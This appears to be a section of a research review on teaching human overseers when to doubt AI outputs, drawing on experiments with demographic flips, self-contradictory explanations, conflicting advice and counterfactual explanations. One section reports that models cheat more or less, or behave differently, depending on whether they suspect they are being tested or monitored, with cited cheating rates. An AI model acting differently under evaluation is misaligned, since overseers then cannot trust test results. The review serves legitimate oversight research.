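Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. The records in each pair had the same vital signs, complaint and medications, but one described a woman and the other a man. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 to 5.

All five models flipped on more than 5% of pairs, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gemini 3 Flash flipped on 11.7%, far above its 0.4% noise level. But the researchers measured noise only for that model, so chance may account for part of Nemotron 3 Super's 43.8% flip rate.

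The direction of the flips is more useful to an overseer than their number. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different scores, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. An overseer could learn from this to recheck low urgency scores given to women. Nemotron flipped far more often, but almost equally in both directions, so an overseer would learn from its pairs only that its scores are unstable.

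Basu and Chakraborty found much less inconsistency. They tested 11 models on invented decisions in ten fields, from criminal sentencing to customer service, and demographic swaps changed 2.2% of decisions on average, which is below their 5% noise estimate. The scale may explain part of the gap, because a five-point score can change more easily than a choice between options such as "interview" and "do not interview". They also tested each model on only about 100 demographic pairs, so even Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't change its decision on any pair, could have a true rate of up to about 3%.

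Changing the source of a claim had larger effects. In finance, 22.6% of investment recommendations flipped when the source changed, for example from a retail investor's blog to a bank's top analyst. These are doubtful examples of inconsistency, though, because a careful human might also give the analyst more weight. Using them as teaching cases could wrongly teach an overseer to distrust the model for doing the same.

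Hospitals may be able to remove demographic flips without teaching anyone. When Young and Matthews deleted the name, age and gender from the descriptions, Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell to 0.5%, about its noise level, and the model agreed only slightly less with the scores from human staff.

### Conduct that changes when a model suspects a test

Pairs can also reveal whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published in December, reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. In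 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more informative figure from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in what direction.

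*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single task. If the figures hold up, the 34% is the better guide for overseers, because their ordinary tasks will not be labelled as part of a benchmark.

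*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Just telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse.

Such pairs are hard to interpret. If a model already treats nearly every task from a tester as a test, adding a line identifying the task as a test will change little, and the model will look consistent when it is not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK institute has tried to address this problem by comparing its test scenarios with records of its staff's real use of Claude Code, a programming agent. The other flip rates in this section are open to the same doubt because nearly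 all of them come from tests.

### What falling flip rates mean for teaching

Targeted training cut the X-ray model's flip rate from 74% to 13%, and larger Qwen 3 models flipped less than smaller ones. But a newer model can be more consistent in one situation and less consistent in another. When users stated the opposite opinion, Huang and Zhang measured a shift of 3 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26 points in its successor, Sonnet 5. When users only mildly questioned the answer, the shift fell from 15 points to 4. An overseer who had learned from Sonnet 4.6 that questioning an answer shifts it more than stating the opposite opinion would be wrong about Sonnet 5.

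When flip rates fall, testers need more runs to find inconsistent pairs. To collect 20 pairs from a model that flips on 20% of inputs, a tester needs about 100 candidates, which takes 1,800 runs if both versions of each candidate are run nine times. At a flip rate of 1%, the tester needs about 2,000 candidates and 36,000 runs.

As models improve, a larger share of the flips she finds will also be false. Suppose that chance or a faulty paraphrase makes 1% of stable pairs look like flips. When the true flip rate is 20%, about 4% of the flips she finds are false, but when it is 1%, about half are. In the X-ray study, 10 of the 114 flips that remained after training came from paraphrases that altered the clinical meaning or reversed the question. People therefore have to check more of the pairs by hand.

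A tester can save effort by searching where the model is unsure. In the X-ray study, a measure of the model's uncertainty was higher about 82% of the time for a question whose answer flipped than for one whose answer stayed the same. But pairs found this way are less typical of the overseer's work. On the ten moral questions where Sonnet 5 was most divided, a stated opinion raised its flip rate by 92 percentage points, compared with 26 over the whole set. A trainer who used only those ten would also have to state the overall rate.

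After each release, a trainer can easily rerun the old pairs and drop those where the model's answer no longer flips. That keeps false examples out of the lesson, but the tester has to repeat the whole search to find new faults. Sonnet 4.6 would have given in to a stated opinion on only a few pairs, and rerunning those would not have shown how many more there were for Sonnet 5.

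## Experiments that show people a model's inconsistency

A direct test of the method would show people pairs of inconsistent outputs from a model, then give them new outputs one at a time and record which right and wrong ones they accept. The closest experiments each leave out part of this. In one, people see a model's inconsistency before they start work, but they give ratings instead of making decisions. In the others, people see conflicting outputs while they decide, so these experiments are better evidence about the effect of displaying inconsistency during a decision than about what people learn from seeing it beforehand.

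### A demonstration with distorted photographs

One of the five introductions in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* showed participants that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a skin lesion could greatly change the AI system's output, even though the lesion was the same. This demonstration comes close to a lesson built on inconsistent pairs, but none of the five introductions was such a lesson.

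All participants first learned the warning signs of melanoma and how to read the system's output. The introductions then differed in the examples they gave. The averages in the table come from the paper's statistical model.

| Introduction | Examples of the system's output | Average trust in its predictions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | 67 |
| Positive | Two confident predictions | 70 |
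| Negative | Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 71 |
| Limitation | One of each, plus the distorted photographs | 73 |

People who saw the demonstration trusted the predictions six points more than people who saw no examples, but some of that difference may come from seeing any examples at all. Full disclosure is a fairer comparison because it used the same kinds of example without the distorted photographs. Trust was two points higher with the demonstration than with full disclosure, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The reported standard error suggests an effect on average trust between a drop of about three points and a rise of about seven, so a collapse of trust is unlikely.

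Trust did not fall, which is odd because people seem to have noticed the demonstration. On a two-question check, those who saw it averaged 3.99 out of 5 and everyone else averaged 3.40. Perhaps participants took openness about a weakness as a sign of a well-made system. Or they may have decided that only distorted photographs were risky and ordinary ones were safe, which would be false reassurance. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

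The demonstration also gave participants little to use later. They learned that rotating a photograph could change the output, but each of the 15 test cases was a single photograph, and the paper describes no rule for spotting the ones whose output would change easily. In the theory's terms, the flips had no cue, so they should have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at finding errors. The ratings did not show this suspicion, and the researchers did not report testing whether people got better at finding errors.

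The paper does analyse calibration, but defines it as the distance between a person's ratings and a benchmark of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw. In three of six such analyses, trust ratings in the limitation group differed significantly from those in the low-information group. The paper's text does not give the direction of the change, so these differences are not evidence that the demonstration improved calibration. The paper also does not report a significant difference in calibration between the limitation group and the full-disclosure group.

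Even a clear improvement on this measure would not show that people had learned when to doubt the system, because someone can match the benchmark while trusting right and wrong predictions equally. The researchers have published their data, so others could check, without recruiting new participants, whether the demonstration widened the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong predictions.

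The paper concludes that the cases people encountered influenced them more than the introduction did. Which set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration of the trust ratings, and the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this gap probably arises because the benchmarks differ between sets, so a person who rates everything at 70 will be close to the benchmark on one set and far from it on another without having noticed anything. In the raw trust ratings, the cases and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation, at 6% and 5%.

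Participants did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. They also never had to accept or reject an output, and an overseer might rate a prediction 65 and still accept it.

### Conflicting answers to one question

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, used outright contradictions and recorded what people finally answered. They began by collecting 60 pairs of responses from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which they had asked the same question twice, asked again in other words, or asked whether its answer was correct. They sorted the differences into five types:

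- **Main answer:** the two responses give different answers, with different supporting details.
- **Detail volume:** the answer is the same, but one response has more details.
- **Detail content:** the answer and the number of details are the same, but the details differ.
- **Detail expansion:** the answer and details are the same, but one response says more about some of them.
- **Paraphrasing:** only the wording differs.

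Paraphrasing was the most common type. Only the first type is sure to be an inconsistency that matters to an overseer, because two responses can give different details and both be right. A trainer who collected any pair of differing responses would get mostly harmless ones.

The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving their own answer, participants read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the assistant's capacity. Of the 252 participants, 144 saw passages that disagreed about the country.

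Disagreement lowered participants' ratings of the assistant's capacity (β = −0.16, in standard deviations) and raised their comprehension scores (β = 0.13). Lee and colleagues suggest that the disagreement made people read more carefully. Some participants described doing so, including one who wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

The comprehension result is less certain than it looks. People who saw conflicting passages and people who saw consistent ones had similar raw scores, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. They entered each possible share as a separate category. But passages agree if all or none of them are correct and disagree otherwise, so the adjustment cannot separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share. The analysis of three passages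 avoids this problem because the researchers grouped the passages by which answer had the majority. In that analysis, disagreement still lowered rated capacity (β = −0.13) but had no significant effect on comprehension.

The final answers are more useful for judging reliance. The table covers only people whose first answer differed from the assistant's, or from its majority answer when the passages disagreed. The top row combines people who read one, two or three passages.

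| Passages | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, almost everyone gave in, whether the assistant was right or wrong. A single dissenting passage made people give in less often, but by about the same amount in both cases. If disagreement had helped them recognise wrong answers, the drop should have been much larger when the assistant was wrong. By the signal detection formulas, d′ stays close to zero (0.00 and 0.07) while the criterion c moves from −1.62 to −0.52, which is the pattern of general caution.

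The last cell contains only 16 people, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%, and the table cannot rule out a real gain in discrimination. The columns also contain different kinds of people. Everyone in the right-hand column started with the correct answer, so they had more reason to resist than people in the left-hand column, but they gave way about as often.

Participants' comments help explain the lack of discrimination. Some who kept their own answer said they had chosen the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, but fluency is a poor guide to whether a language model is right. Others counted how often each answer appeared, including one who was confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three."

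Based on a simulation from these data, Lee and colleagues recommend that systems show one answer when the model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. One question about Nobel prizes is weak support for this recommendation. The bigger limit for teaching is that the experiment ended after this question, so we don't know how participants who had just seen the assistant contradict itself would have treated its next answer.

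### Explanations that contradict themselves

A single response can also contain a contradiction. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in two ways in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial response was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant ended up with its wrong answer.

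Participants who noticed a contradiction, within a response or between responses, often asked more questions. One wanted to know whether Tesla had unveiled its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. For an overseer, checking facts this way is better than simply rejecting the output, but it requires the time and means to check. Another participant trusted ChatGPT less because it "doesn't answer these simple questions consistently". Her doubt could lead to calibrated trust if she applied it only to similar questions, and otherwise to blanket distrust.

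Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an AI system called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. Theta was right half the time, and participants got no feedback. Some responses came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

The researchers found unplanted contradictions in three of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Another described skin as having a higher percentage of water than lungs, but then listed 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live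 young, but then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself, a significant drop (p = 0.002). They also rated the contradictory justifications lower, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59. In their comments at the end, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

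This is a real reduction in overreliance on those items, but the contradictions may not be the only cause. They were not assigned at random, and all of them came from three questions whose wrong answers people may have found easier to doubt. A stronger experiment would use two explanations for each question, one with a contradiction and one without, and give each to a random half of the participants.

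The other reason is that each of these contradictions revealed the right answer. A reader who divides 213 by 430 knows that the claim about Brazil is false. With the effusion pair, a radiologist who sees a yes and a no still has to look at the X-ray to find out which is wrong. So the drop may show that people can use correct information when it is in front of them, which is a different skill from knowing when to doubt a model. On this reading, the 69.7% is more striking, because it means that most people accepted an answer even though its own explanation showed it was wrong.

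The study also can't show how often people would reject a right answer whose explanation contained a contradiction, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. Participants accepted about 79% of right answers that had explanations. If contradictions would not have changed that rate, they raise d′ from about −0.16 to 0.29, which would indicate calibration. If they would have lowered it by 13.6 points, as they did for wrong answers, d′ hardly changes, which would indicate blanket distrust. The data fit both possibilities equally well.

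A language model can easily give a correct answer and then get a supporting detail wrong. An overseer who had learned to reject every response containing a contradiction would reject those correct answers too.

### Several AI systems on one screen

Other researchers have shown people the outputs of several AI systems at once. This is even less like showing them inconsistent pairs, since two systems can disagree without either contradicting itself. But people face much the same problem when the outputs conflict, and these experiments include enough wrong outputs to compare how people respond to right and wrong advice.

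Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI systems on three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each system was right on 70% of the cases. Participants made a prediction, read the systems' advice with explanations, and made a final prediction. The table shows how often people in the three-system groups changed their first answer when most of the systems disagreed with it.

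| Task | Systems | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| | Split two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| | Split two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| | Split two to one | 37% | 35% |

In all three tasks, people followed split advice much less than unanimous advice, whether the majority was right or wrong. When the advice was split, they switched to right and wrong majorities at nearly the same rates. Their confidence fell after split advice and mostly rose after unanimous advice. This matches what Lee and colleagues found with conflicting passages, in a study with far more decisions.

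But a split can be a good reason for caution, so this should not be called blanket distrust. If three systems were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, a unanimous answer would be right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70% of the time. Someone who trusted unanimous answers more would then accept more right outputs overall because the display showed her which answers were unanimous, even if she could not tell a good majority from a bad one within the split cases.

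The splits arose naturally, so the cases with split advice may also have been harder or less familiar, which could account for some of the difference between the rows. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams of people who answered questions with help from AI systems, has the same limitation. Those teams changed their answers more readily when the systems agreed and more often failed to use good advice when the systems disagreed.

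People with advice from three systems were more accurate than those with advice from one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Advice from five systems did not improve accuracy further. When the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion.

### When agreement misleads

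An experiment can remove the difference in difficulty by choosing cases so that the model is right equally often whether its answers agree or conflict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI model, GPT-5.1, gave one verdict on each car from its photographs, one from its specifications, and one from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers picked the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they conflicted.

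| Separate verdicts | Shown to participants? | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflict | No | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Showing people a conflict had almost no effect. Ignoring it was correct because conflict did not predict errors in this experiment, although participants could not have known that. Showing them agreement made them accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, and their acceptance of wrong advice rose by 12.5 points. They treated two verdicts from the same model as if they came from two independent appraisers who agreed.

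The used-car results suggest a risk in showing overseers a model's answers to two wordings of every question. When both answers contain the same error, overseers could become more likely to accept it. Whether showing both answers helped overall would depend on how many errors the differing answers exposed. Telling overseers that a model can make the same mistake twice could lower the risk, but Mishra and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

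Team accuracy is misleading here too. People who saw only the combined verdict were 61.8% accurate, and those who also saw the separate verdicts and an explanation for each were 66.9% accurate. But the second group caught fewer of the model's errors, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. Their accuracy was higher only because they deferred more often to a model that was more accurate than they were.

It is less clear why conflict had no effect here when it made people cautious in the other experiments. Mishra and colleagues point out that nobody told participants what a conflict meant and the verdicts from photographs tended to favour "reasonable", so people may not have taken those verdicts seriously. Participants may also have assumed that the combined verdict had already settled the conflict, whereas readers of the Nobel passages had to settle conflicts themselves. The researchers did not record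 whether people looked at the separate verdicts, so some may never have noticed the conflict.

Mishra and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI system's advice reduced reliance on that advice whether it was right or wrong. They also cite Reingold and colleagues, who found that adding an explanation of each model's prediction to a signal that the models disagreed could increase overreliance. So explaining each of the conflicting answers may not help people resolve the conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people how strongly disagreement predicts errors and explaining the conflict itself, instead of justifying each answer separately. An onboarding lesson could do both, but their experiment didn't include one.

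### What people conclude about the model

Interviews give some idea of what people conclude from inconsistency. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, both a display with one GPT-4 response to a question and a display with ten responses to a single question. Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the model seemed showed no significant differences between the displays, but with 19 people the study could have detected only a large effect.

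The comments varied widely. Five participants saw contradictory responses from GPT-4 to a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. One decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another said that its logic was poor but that it was good at providing and summarising information. A third said she could not predict what the system would do next time.

A trainer would hope for the second conclusion, because it links errors to a type of question that an overseer can recognise. But it is a large inference from ten answers to one puzzle, and the participant drew partly on earlier experience with such models. Nobody then tested whether she treated answers to logic questions and factual questions differently.

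Some participants drew conclusions that the designers of such a lesson would not want. One saw differing accounts of who invented the light bulb and took the variety as evidence that the model was knowledgeable. Another, who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, trusted the model more because all ten responses agreed. Swoopes and colleagues warn against relying on consistency alone.

These reactions suggest that a trainer should not leave people to interpret an inconsistent pair alone. People can take the same flip for ignorance, broad knowledge or a weakness in one kind of task. Some readers in Lee and colleagues' experiment also thought conflicting sources had confused the assistant, when the researchers had chosen which passages to show.

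### What each design left unmeasured

None of the experiments below measured whether people who had seen a model's inconsistency later accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones when they saw each output on its own. The last column lists the other main gaps.

| Experiment | When people saw inconsistency | What it measured | What it left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* | Before the task | Trust ratings and estimates of accuracy for 15 predictions | Decisions to accept or reject |
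| Lee and colleagues | During one question | Rated capacity, comprehension and final answers | Responses to any other question |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | During some questions | Agreement with wrong answers | Agreement with right answers whose explanations contain a contradiction |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | During many of 50 cases | Switching to right and wrong majorities | The effect of a split on cases of equal difficulty |
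| Mishra and colleagues | During half of 16 cases | Acceptance of right and wrong advice | Use of conflict when it does predict errors |
| Swoopes and colleagues | During one question | Questionnaires and interviews | Decisions about right and wrong answers |

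## Experiments with counterfactual and contrastive explanations

In several experiments on counterfactual explanations, people studied explained examples and then faced new cases without help. The experiments on inconsistency did not do this. However, the counterfactual explanations were not lessons about a model's faults, so the results apply to inconsistent pairs only to the extent that the pairs resemble those explanations.

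### A drink-driving app

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used a simulated app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five facts: units drunk, body weight, gender, time spent drinking, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. If John has drunk four units and the app puts him over the limit, its counterfactual explanation is that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three.

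Like an inconsistent pair, this explanation shows two nearly identical inputs with different outputs. But drinking less does lower the alcohol in John's blood, so both outputs can be right. The explanation shows a user where the app's answer changes and gives her no reason to doubt the app. To find an inconsistent pair, a tester would change something that should not matter, such as the unit for John's weight, entering 165 pounds instead of 75 kilograms. If the app then put him under the limit, one of its two answers would have to be wrong.

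Some counterfactual explanations are also inconsistent pairs. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a round red postbox for a red light. The explanation is that the car would not have made this mistake if the postbox had been square. A square postbox is still a postbox, so the right answer stays the same while the output changes. The pair also has a cue that a safety driver could use, since she can watch for round red objects.

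Software that generates counterfactuals often looks for the smallest change that flips the output. In a photograph, that can be a change to a few pixels that nobody can see. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to create their own counterfactual explanations for images that a model had got wrong, people made larger, meaningful changes, which brought the image closer to a typical member of the contrasting category. Similarly, if a trainer uses software to search for inconsistent pairs, the pairs with almost identical inputs may look the most striking but contain no difference that an overseer could learn to notice.

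### Predicting what a model will do

Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 127 people predict SafeLimit's answers. Each person first judged 40 drinkers and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also got counterfactual explanations, a second got causal explanations, such as John being over the limit because he drank four units, and a third got only the answers. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without seeing answers or explanations.

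Over both phases, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with answers alone. Someone guessing between "over" and "under" would have been right half the time. The counterfactual group judged about two more drinkers in every 40 correctly than the group with answers alone, a significant difference. Its lead over the causal group was not significant. The researchers found no sign that the counterfactual group's advantage shrank in the second phase, which is mildly encouraging for lessons given before work starts, although the second phase followed within minutes.

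People in all groups got better at judging from gender and from a full or empty stomach between the phases, but not from weight, units or time. Gender and stomach fullness had only two possible values each, while the other facts had more. An overseer may also find it easier to learn a cue that is either present or absent than one that comes in degrees.

SafeLimit always followed its formula, and the researchers counted its answers as correct, so people could learn how the app worked but not when it failed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied a task closer to an overseer's job, using models that were wrong on half of the test cases. They collected 2,166 responses from trained undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

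In one version of their test, people studied 16 examples, each with the right answer and the model's output, and then predicted the model's output on new cases. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new cases again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. Because the model was wrong half the time, a person who simply worked out the right answer would have scored 50%. Scoring higher meant predicting some of its errors. (Some reviews may have misled people and the model alike, though, and a person who made the same mistake as the model would have got credit for it.)

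In the other version, people saw an input, the right answer and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for a slightly edited copy of the input. The two outputs differed about half the time. This test directly measures whether people can tell which small edits will change a model's output.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. One of them, Decision Boundary, was counterfactual: it showed a series of small edits to an input that ended in a different output. Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted the model's output about 70% of the time on new cases and 63% on edited copies. With Decision Boundary, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on new cases and rose by 2.5 points on edited copies. Both changes have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment found no benefit but could have missed a fairly large one.

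Two other methods produced significant gains. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income records. A method that showed people a similar known case raised it by 10 points on edited copies. But the main results contain 20 comparisons, and about one of them would reach significance by chance even if no explanation worked.

The counterfactuals for film reviews were often odd sentences. The model judged one review, which described a "bittersweet film", to be positive, and the explanation was that it would have judged "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" to be negative. People then had to predict the verdict on another edited version that called the film "teary". They could not easily tell which changes in the explanation had mattered, or whether "teary" would affect the verdict as "sappy" had. A single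 inconsistent pair has the same weakness if its two inputs differ in several ways.

### Learning by trying to flip a model

People might learn more if they could make the changes themselves. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let 173 participants do this with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's prediction for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text to change the prediction. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay. They saw the model's prediction and confidence change as they typed.

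A successful edit therefore produced something close to an inconsistent pair. The model gave different verdicts on the two versions, although both described the same stay and the rewording did not change whether the original was genuine. Each person worked on 30 reviews and edited each one an average of 7.5 times.

Some groups also got explanations while they practised on 20 of the reviews. One test review without explanations followed every two practice reviews. The table gives results for people who worked with BERT, an early language model from Google.

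| Help during practice | Model's verdict guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| Words highlighted by LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Words highlighted by integrated gradients, a similar method | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Words highlighted by a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights, plus lists of typical words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Only the lists clearly helped people flip BERT's classifications. They gave 20 words typical of reviews that BERT classified as genuine and 20 typical of those it classified as fake. To make them, the researchers trained a much simpler model to copy BERT's classifications and took the words it weighted most heavily. People who had seen the lists could still use what they had learned after the lists were removed.

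The lists are general rules about the model, while the highlights from LIME and integrated gradients explained one verdict at a time. This supports giving overseers a description of a failure pattern along with the pairs, instead of leaving them to find the pattern themselves. The group without explanations could see how their edits affected dozens of versions, but still flipped only one test review in eight. Every group could edit reviews, though, so the experiment cannot show how much they learned from editing.

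People who could flip the model's verdict more often were no better at guessing it. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few links between words and verdicts without understanding how the model combines them. Knowing a few influential words is enough to push the verdict one way, but not to predict the original verdict, because a review contains many words that pull in different directions. The guessing figures also cover the whole session, including the first reviews, before anyone had learned anything, so they could hide some improvement later on.

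Neither skill is quite what an overseer needs, because nobody in this experiment had to decide whether a verdict was wrong.

### Arguments against the model's answer

A contrastive explanation sets out why one answer might be right and another wrong, which makes it closer than most explanations to what a person sees when a model contradicts itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether claims were true. Some saw a language model's explanation supporting its verdict, and others saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false.

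When the one-sided explanation was right, people who saw only that explanation judged 87% of claims correctly, while people who saw both sides judged 73% correctly. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides did significantly better. Showing both sides therefore reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Overall, seeing both sides was not significantly better than reading only passages found by a search.

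Si and colleagues point out that language models can argue convincingly for a false statement, so people often struggled to tell which side was right. Readers in Lee and colleagues' study had the same trouble with conflicting passages about Nobel prizes.

The timing of the argument may matter. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations, in which an AI system keeps its answer but gives reasons why that answer might be wrong. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses from written symptoms. Each person gave an answer, saw the system's answer and confidence, made a final choice and then learned the correct answer. After every case, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

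Without counter-explanations, the doctors' trust in the system strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. When the system contradicted their first answer, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. An argument against the system's answer is most useful to a doctor who trusts the system too much, and might harm one who already rejects most of its correct advice.

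Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the system show counter-explanations only when a person's trust was 9 or 10. In those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the system. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%, which means that the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones grew. If people had just become equally reluctant to accept both, the sum would have stayed the same.

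Counter-explanations helped less when the system gave them on every case. When the system was overconfident, people in high-trust moments did worse with them than people who got none. Inconsistent pairs in an onboarding course have a similar drawback, since a trainer usually shows them to everyone before knowing which overseers will trust the model too much.

In another of the experiments, forcing people with high trust to pause for ten seconds also reduced overreliance, so part of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing down rather than from the arguments. The comparison covers only moments of high trust, and counter-explanations could change who reaches that level of trust. A hospital using this method would also have to keep asking its doctors how much they trusted the system, because the researchers could not reliably infer high trust from people's earlier decisions.

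One experiment in the series used a model's real inconsistency. Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, answered each science question ten times, and the system recommended the most common answer. If a person's trust was high and at least one answer differed from the recommendation, the system also showed the reasoning behind a different answer. If trust was low, it showed reasoning that supported the recommendation.

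When trust was high, people switched to wrong answers 42.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% in a group that saw no reasoning. The paper does not give the matching figure for right answers. When trust was low, supporting reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 34.9% to 55.6%. Across both trust levels, the sum of overreliance and underreliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, and final accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

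This result is more hopeful than those from earlier experiments in which people saw a model give inconsistent answers. But the gain in accuracy comes partly from the supporting reasoning, and people saw the dissent while they were deciding. The experiment did not test whether they would be more careful on later questions where the system showed them only one answer.

### When checking is cheap

Many experiments have found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is often because reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer if the effort is too great. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance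 only if it makes checking much easier.

One experiment tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the system also highlighted its path to the exit. When it was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following the path.

The first study had 340 participants and used mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Without highlighted paths, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, but they reduced it on the largest. Following a highlighted path saves a lot of work in a large maze, while a small maze is easy to solve without help.

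Later studies varied the effort required and the reward. When the system gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In a study of 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

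These studies focused on wrong answers, so they provide less evidence on whether people also rejected right ones. But in the largest mazes, highlighted paths also raised overall accuracy. If being more suspicious made people reject some right answers, they must have caught a larger number of wrong ones.

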